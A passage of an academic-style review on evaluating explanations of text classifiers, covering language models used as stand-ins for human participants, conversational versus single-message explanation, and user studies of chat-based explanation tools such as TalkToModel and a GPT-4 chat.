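The ConSim researchers had better evidence to cite. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated a study of people, replacing the participants with seven language models. In the original study, an app judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. It explained its judgements either by their cause or by what would have changed them. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's judgement in 16 new cases, and said how confident they were.

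The original study reached nine statistical conclusions on questions such as whether one type of explanation was more helpful than the other. The two best language models reproduced six of them. One of those models, Qwen 2 72B, reproduced all the conclusions about predictions, which are the most relevant to simulatability. However, its success rates differed from people's, especially for the chemicals. All the models did worst on confidence.

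The results also depended on details that have no counterpart in a human study. The models generally matched people more closely when they had access to their earlier answers, and averaging over repeated runs improved the match in 11 of 14 cases. The small version of Llama 3 matched people more closely than the large one.

This is encouraging, but it comes from one study of two similar kinds of explanation, and the models' training data may have included the original study. The cases were short lists of facts, such as a person's weight and number of drinks. Film reviews are different because readers can form an opinion of them without the explanation.

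### When is a model's score informative about people?

If a language model succeeds in using an explanation, the explanation contains usable information, but a layperson might not find it. For example, only a trained program could link the word "Posting" to atheism. Failure can be more informative, because if several capable models gain nothing from an explanation on a task they can't solve unaided, there is little reason to expect a layperson to gain from it. Language models are therefore better suited to ruling out poor explanations than to choosing the best one.

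Comparing a person with a language model is fairest when both start with similar knowledge. In Hong and Roth's test of GPT-4's explanations, the weaker language model gained about twice as much as the stronger one. A layperson may know less than either model about surgery but more about being bored by a film, so the same explanation could help a person more or less than it helps a model.

The form of the explanation also matters. In Schuff and colleagues' experiments, people overrated long words because their coloured area was larger. A language model that receives the scores as text sees no coloured area, so its results can't reveal this mistake. ConSim uses its four signs because, in early trials, they worked better for the language model than numbers or words such as "high" and "low". Nobody knows whether the signs are also clearest for people.

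A stand-in can behave more like people if it learns from their decisions. Shu and colleagues studied hints for spotting posts written by AI. The hints helped readers more when a program trained on people's decisions guided how they were written than when a language model's decisions did. That program had to predict what people would do, including their mistakes, whereas the simulators in ConSim only had to predict the classifier's decisions.

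### What a proper check would involve

To validate a simulator, researchers would have to give laypeople and the simulator the same texts and examples, and test both with and without the same explanations. They should then compare how much the explanations improved each one's score. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, since a person and a language model that both ignored the explanations and read only the film reviews would agree almost perfectly.

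The test should include explanations that ought to fail, such as random highlights and bare label names. If the bare names raise the simulator's score but don't help people predict the classifier's mistakes, the simulator is a poor substitute, even if it agrees with people about everything else. It would also be useful to check whether explanations help the simulator and people on the same cases. Hase and colleagues found only weak agreement between the language model T5 and three researchers about which explanations had helped. The simulator should also pass the test with classifiers and texts that were not used to choose it or adjust its instructions.

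Such a check needs many participants. If people predict about 65% of labels correctly, researchers need roughly 1,400 independent judgements of each explanation method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. In the 2026 tests with visible names, the best concept method led the others by less than two points. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take about 16,000 judgements per method, so a study of ordinary size could check only whether people and simulators agree about large differences.

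## Is one message enough, or does explaining take a conversation?

In Treviso and Martins' game, the explainer sends one message and the layperson names a label. The layperson can't ask why a word is in the message or say they wanted to know something else. The person who wrote our film review would probably do both. After hearing that "waste" made the label negative, they might ask about the joke at the end, learn that it counted slightly against the film, and only then wonder whether the program recognises jokes.

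### Explanation as a social practice

Some researchers regard explanation as a social practice and object that the one-message model treats the recipient as passive, someone who takes in information but has no part in shaping it. They don't think tailoring the message to the recipient's job or expertise is enough, because a person's understanding changes during an explanation. They also deny that anyone can decide beforehand what needs explaining. For example, the person who wrote the review would not have thought to ask whether the program recognises jokes without first hearing the answer about this one.

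*Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) describes how the explainer and the recipient build understanding together. The explainer monitors what the recipient has grasped and provides scaffolding, meaning support that fits the recipient's current level and leads to the next step. The recipient steers the explanation with cues, such as questions or objections.

This is a framework for research rather than a finding. It implies that people should understand a decision better after an exchange than after the best single message, and researchers can test that prediction.

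### Explaining without revealing the machinery

Keenan and Sokol's own argument comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He held that other people's thoughts are closed to us, so each listener constructs their own meaning, prompted by what the speaker says. He therefore rejected the common view that communication transfers a thought from speaker to listener. If a friend explains that she left a party early because she was tired, we learn nothing about her brain, but we know enough to offer sympathy or to point out that she went on to another party.

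*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) applies this to AI. A system is transparent if people with enough skill can see how it works, whether or not it does anything to help them. It is explainable if it responds to requests by describing its decision in a new way the person can use. The explanation succeeds if that person "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate". Esposito concludes that developers can explain a classifier without making it simpler and perhaps less accurate.

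Keenan and Sokol add that people judge the same information by different standards depending on the setting. A court asks whether the reason for refusing a loan was legal, and a scientist asks whether it is true. So a single explanation optimised in advance is unlikely to suit everyone.

Like Luhmann's theory, the signalling game doesn't require the layperson to share the classifier's internal state. The two differ on what counts as success, as a layperson who can name the label "negative" may still be unable to object to it.

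But being able to object isn't enough if the explanation is false. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented review, "Iran" caused the negative label, but the explainer highlighted "disappointed". The reviewer could object at length and still be discussing a word that didn't cause the label. Esposito expects the information in an explanation to differ in most cases from what the machine used, while Keenan and Sokol warn that explanations produced after the decision may be misleading because their correctness often can't be guaranteed. Luhmann's theory gives a good reason not to demand every detail of the classifier's workings, but it doesn't justify accepting an explanation that misstates them.

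### A protocol for disagreeing

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, set out formal rules for an exchange in which the recipient can answer back. Each side sends a prediction and an explanation, with a tag that gives its reaction to the other side's last message:

- **Ratify:** the sender agrees with both the prediction and the explanation.
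- **Revise:** the sender has changed its own view and now agrees.
- **Refute:** the sender disputes the prediction or the explanation.
- **Reject:** the sender can accept neither, for example because the message makes no sense to it.

Suppose the program first explains that our review is negative because the closing joke makes fun of the film. The review's author agrees that it is negative but refutes the explanation, since the joke made fun of the author and the real complaint was about wasted time. The program revises its model and now cites the phrase "what a waste of time". The author ratifies this, and the exchange ends.

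Baskar and colleagues call an exchange intelligible for one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. Here the author ratified and the program revised, so the exchange has two-way intelligibility. If the program had ignored the objection and repeated itself until the author gave up, the exchange would have been intelligible for neither side.

The protocol improves on counting correct labels because it records disagreement about the reason separately from disagreement about the label. Baskar and colleagues applied it to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a program's Covid-19 predictions and explanations for 30 chest X-rays. The radiologist considered 21 predictions correct but only 17 explanations sufficient. In the protocol's terms, the radiologist ratified 17 messages, refuted 11 and rejected 2. The program couldn't reply, so the exchanges were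 at best intelligible in one direction.

However, the protocol rewards a program for giving a reason the author likes, even if that reason doesn't explain the past decision. In the film example, the program changed its model to suit the author. That may have improved the classifier, but the new reason doesn't explain the label that the old model chose. Changing only the explanation would be worse, because the author would then ratify a false one.

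A program that reports its reasons accurately could also fail. If a classifier relied on the word "Posting", a user might understand this and still refute it as an absurd reason. The program could only repeat its explanation, and the exchange would count as unintelligible. Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that a refutation alone doesn't show whether the recipient disagreed with the message or didn't understand it.

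### Fitting the message to the recipient

An explainer can also adapt to its audience without holding a conversation. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained explainers using the rational speech act model. In this model, speakers and listeners reason about each other, as they do in Harding and colleagues' account. In the paper's example, one of three friends has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. If Bob mentions "my friend with glasses", Alice can infer that he means the one without a hat, because otherwise he would have mentioned the hat.

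Their experiments explain the decisions of image classifiers, not text classifiers. A program called the speaker receives the classifier's internal numbers for a picture and sends a few claims from a fixed list, each marked true or false. One claim might concern the colour of a bird's head. A second program, the listener, sees only these claims and names the label that the classifier chose. Training repeats two steps:

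1. The speaker produces four candidate explanations for each picture. The researchers rank them, and the speaker learns to prefer the better one in each pair.
2. The listener learns to name the classifier's label from the new speaker's explanations.

The ranking uses this score:

score = fidelity + α × (probability that the listener gives to the classifier's label)

Fidelity is the share of claims that are correct for the picture, except that correctly marking a claim as false earns only 0.4 of a point. The "literal" speaker has α set to 0 and ignores the listener, while the "pragmatic" speaker has α set to 0.2.

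Suppose one explanation of a bird picture lists six features that the bird has, but many species share them, so the listener gives the right label a probability of only 0.1. Its fidelity is 1, so its score is 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.02. A second explanation lists five features that the bird has and one that it lacks, and raises the probability to 0.8. Its fidelity is 5.4/6 = 0.9, so its score is 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.06, and the speaker learns to prefer it.

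The table shows how often the listener named the classifier's label.

| Pictures | Possible labels | Claims sent | Literal speaker | Pragmatic speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.49% | 52.76% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 300 | 12 | 33.72% | 67.10% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.62% | 98.72% |

Teneggi and colleagues also simulated listeners with different preferences. For the X-rays, they added everyday descriptions to the list of medical findings, then trained one speaker for a "doctor" who preferred medical terms and another for a "patient" who preferred plain ones. Each speaker shifted towards its listener's vocabulary, and the listeners named the label about as often as before. The method requires only a recipient's preferences between pairs of explanations, so real patients could in principle supply them.

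In a test, 40 people each read 20 explanations and chose among five bird species without seeing the pictures. They did better with the pragmatic speakers than with the literal one, especially when the speaker had learned to avoid features that most people find hard to distinguish. But the researchers had picked species that the listener programs identified well, which favoured the pragmatic speakers.

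The method has the same weakness as the communication success rate (CSR). The claims describe the picture, but the classifier need not have used the features they mention. The score can even favour a false claim. Replacing one of six correct features with a false one loses 0.17 points, but the score still rises overall if the false claim raises the listener's probability by more than 0.83. Such large gains are probably rare with six claims, but with twelve a gain of 0.42 is enough.

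### What people want from a conversation

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanation methods such as LIME in their work. Of the 26, 25 wanted to hold a conversation with a model about its decisions, and 24 wanted the system to tell them how accurate its explanations were. One called it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation and be unable to follow up. These were experienced users talking about a tool they hoped for, so the interviews show that specialists want conversation, but not that it works or that laypeople want it.

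Some of the same researchers then built such a tool, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022). It uses a language model to translate typed questions into commands, runs the commands on the classifier, and puts the results into prewritten sentences, which keeps the language model from inventing an answer. The researchers compared it with a dashboard, where users click through screens to find charts and scores. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes classifier with each tool.

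The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7% with the dashboard. Of the questions they answered, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

This is a large improvement in finding information. One question was whether glucose was more important than age for a particular patient's prediction, and a user could type that in almost word for word. Participants could use the tool throughout, so the study didn't test whether they could predict what the classifier would do next.

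*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) set a harder task. People saw explanations of three neural networks that made identical predictions for different reasons, and had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new data. Choosing correctly required understanding the explanations. Talking freely with human experts improved people's choices and their reported comprehension and trust. An expert's answers can therefore help, but we can't infer much from this about whether a program's answers do.

 

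Researchers have studied text classifiers less than models that use tables of patient or loan data. *InterroLang* (2023) describes a dialogue system for explaining language-processing models. Users rated 62.5% of the system's written reasons as helpful, compared with about 42% of its word scores and 27% of its altered texts that would change the label. They rated each answer separately, and users may still learn nothing about the model from an answer that sounds helpful.

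### Does conversation improve understanding?

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could predict a classifier's labels. Most participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The classifier labeled people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed its labels for several people without help, then studied similar cases with explanations, and finally predicted the labels for the original cases again. One group clicked on questions in a list and received answers in a chat window, while the other got all the same answers at once in a written report.

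The two groups started out about equal, but by the end the group that chose its questions predicted the classifier's decisions significantly better (p = 0.004). Its members didn't feel they understood the classifier any better. Those who improved most asked more questions, and typically asked about the most important features before asking what would happen if a single feature changed.

The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with a meaningless feature they had planted in the data. This was meant to catch inattention, but it could also remove people whom the explanations had confused. The remaining groups were almost equal in size, 53 and 54, which is mildly reassuring.

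He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) studied decisions instead in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing a classifier's advice, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chat with buttons, a similar chat that referred back to the participant's own reasons, or a free-form chat with GPT-4.

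The third column below covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the classifier was right. The fourth covers the reverse.

| Explanations | Correct decisions | Switched to the right advice | Kept their own right answer | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat about their own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
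| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the classifier more, including when it was wrong. Participants who chatted with GPT-4 gave up a correct answer nearly nine times out of ten, significantly more often than those with the dashboard. The chat participants also spent almost three times as long as people without explanations, but made no better decisions overall.

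In the abstract, the researchers write that conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in how well participants felt they understood the system. On an objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than all the other groups with explanations. That measure is rough, because it compared the features that participants said had influenced their own decisions with those that mattered most to the classifier. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study. Still, the overreliance is hard to dismiss, and people who trusted the system more were more likely to rely on it too much. On one of three trust scales, which covers how understandable and predictable a system seems, the dashboard group and both groups with button chats scored significantly higher than people who saw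 only the advice, but the GPT-4 group didn't.

In a smaller study, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*) gave 42 people graphs showing how a model predicted the number of bicycle rentals. Half could ask a language model about the graphs, and half had a fixed page of questions and answers. Everyone then took a test without this help. The chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, and the other group 47%. The groups were also about equally good at spotting where the model went wrong (34% and 31%) and at predicting rentals. None of the differences was significant. Participants made only modest use of the help, and the graphs already showed exactly how the model worked, so a conversation had little to add.

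Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a chat and a dashboard that explained the same heart-disease classifier. The study had only five participants, too few to establish which works better. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination, since the chat was easier to start with and the dashboard showed more at once. The chat's language model chooses which analysis to run, but the result goes directly to the user, so the model can't misreport it or put it into simpler words.

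These results conflict less than they seem to. Mindlin and colleagues compared letting people choose their own questions with giving them everything at once. The dashboard built by He and colleagues already let people choose what to look at, so that study mainly tested the chat format. The evidence supports giving laypeople control over what they learn, but it doesn't yet show that they understand a classifier better when a fluent language model explains it.

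### Scoring a conversation

Defenders of single-message explanations can reply that they are at least easy to evaluate. Researchers can send the same five words to many people, count the correct answers and compare that count with the one for five random words. In a conversation, people ask different questions and get different answers, so a good result may reflect a skilful questioner or more time spent on the task.

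That is a reason to design the test carefully, not to give up on conversation. CSR itself extends to several turns, since the layperson can name the label after each one. But a recipient who already knows the label, like our author, has nothing to gain on that test. A better version would ask the recipient to predict the classifier's labels for altered reviews:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ [L(x′ₙ, dₜ) = C(x′ₙ)]

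Here x′ₙ is an altered review, dₜ is everything the two sides have said up to turn t, and the other symbols mean the same as in the CSR formula. S(0) is the score before any explanation. The value of turn t is S(t) − S(t − 1).

To find out whether asking questions matters, researchers could have one group ask questions about the classifier's decision and give a second group the transcripts of those conversations. Both groups would receive the same information, but only the first would have chosen it.

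| Group | Before | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks its own questions | 60 | 66 | 74 | 75 |
| Reads someone else's conversation | 60 | 66 | 69 | 70 |

The first message adds 6 points for both groups, and the third adds only 1. Being able to ask questions adds 5 points by the end.

The classifier would have to stay fixed throughout, unlike the program in Baskar and colleagues' protocol, or a later answer might describe a different model. Each test would need new altered reviews of similar difficulty. Separate groups could stop after different numbers of turns, so that practice on earlier tests didn't inflate later scores. The researchers should also include decisions that the classifier gets wrong and record how often people keep their own correct answer, as He and colleagues did. Otherwise, the study could miss the harm when a persuasive explainer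 talks people out of correct answers.

To detect a five-point difference, such a test would again need more than a thousand judgements in each group. Participants in He and colleagues' study spent about six minutes per decision when they chatted with GPT-4, and at that pace each group would need more than 100 hours.
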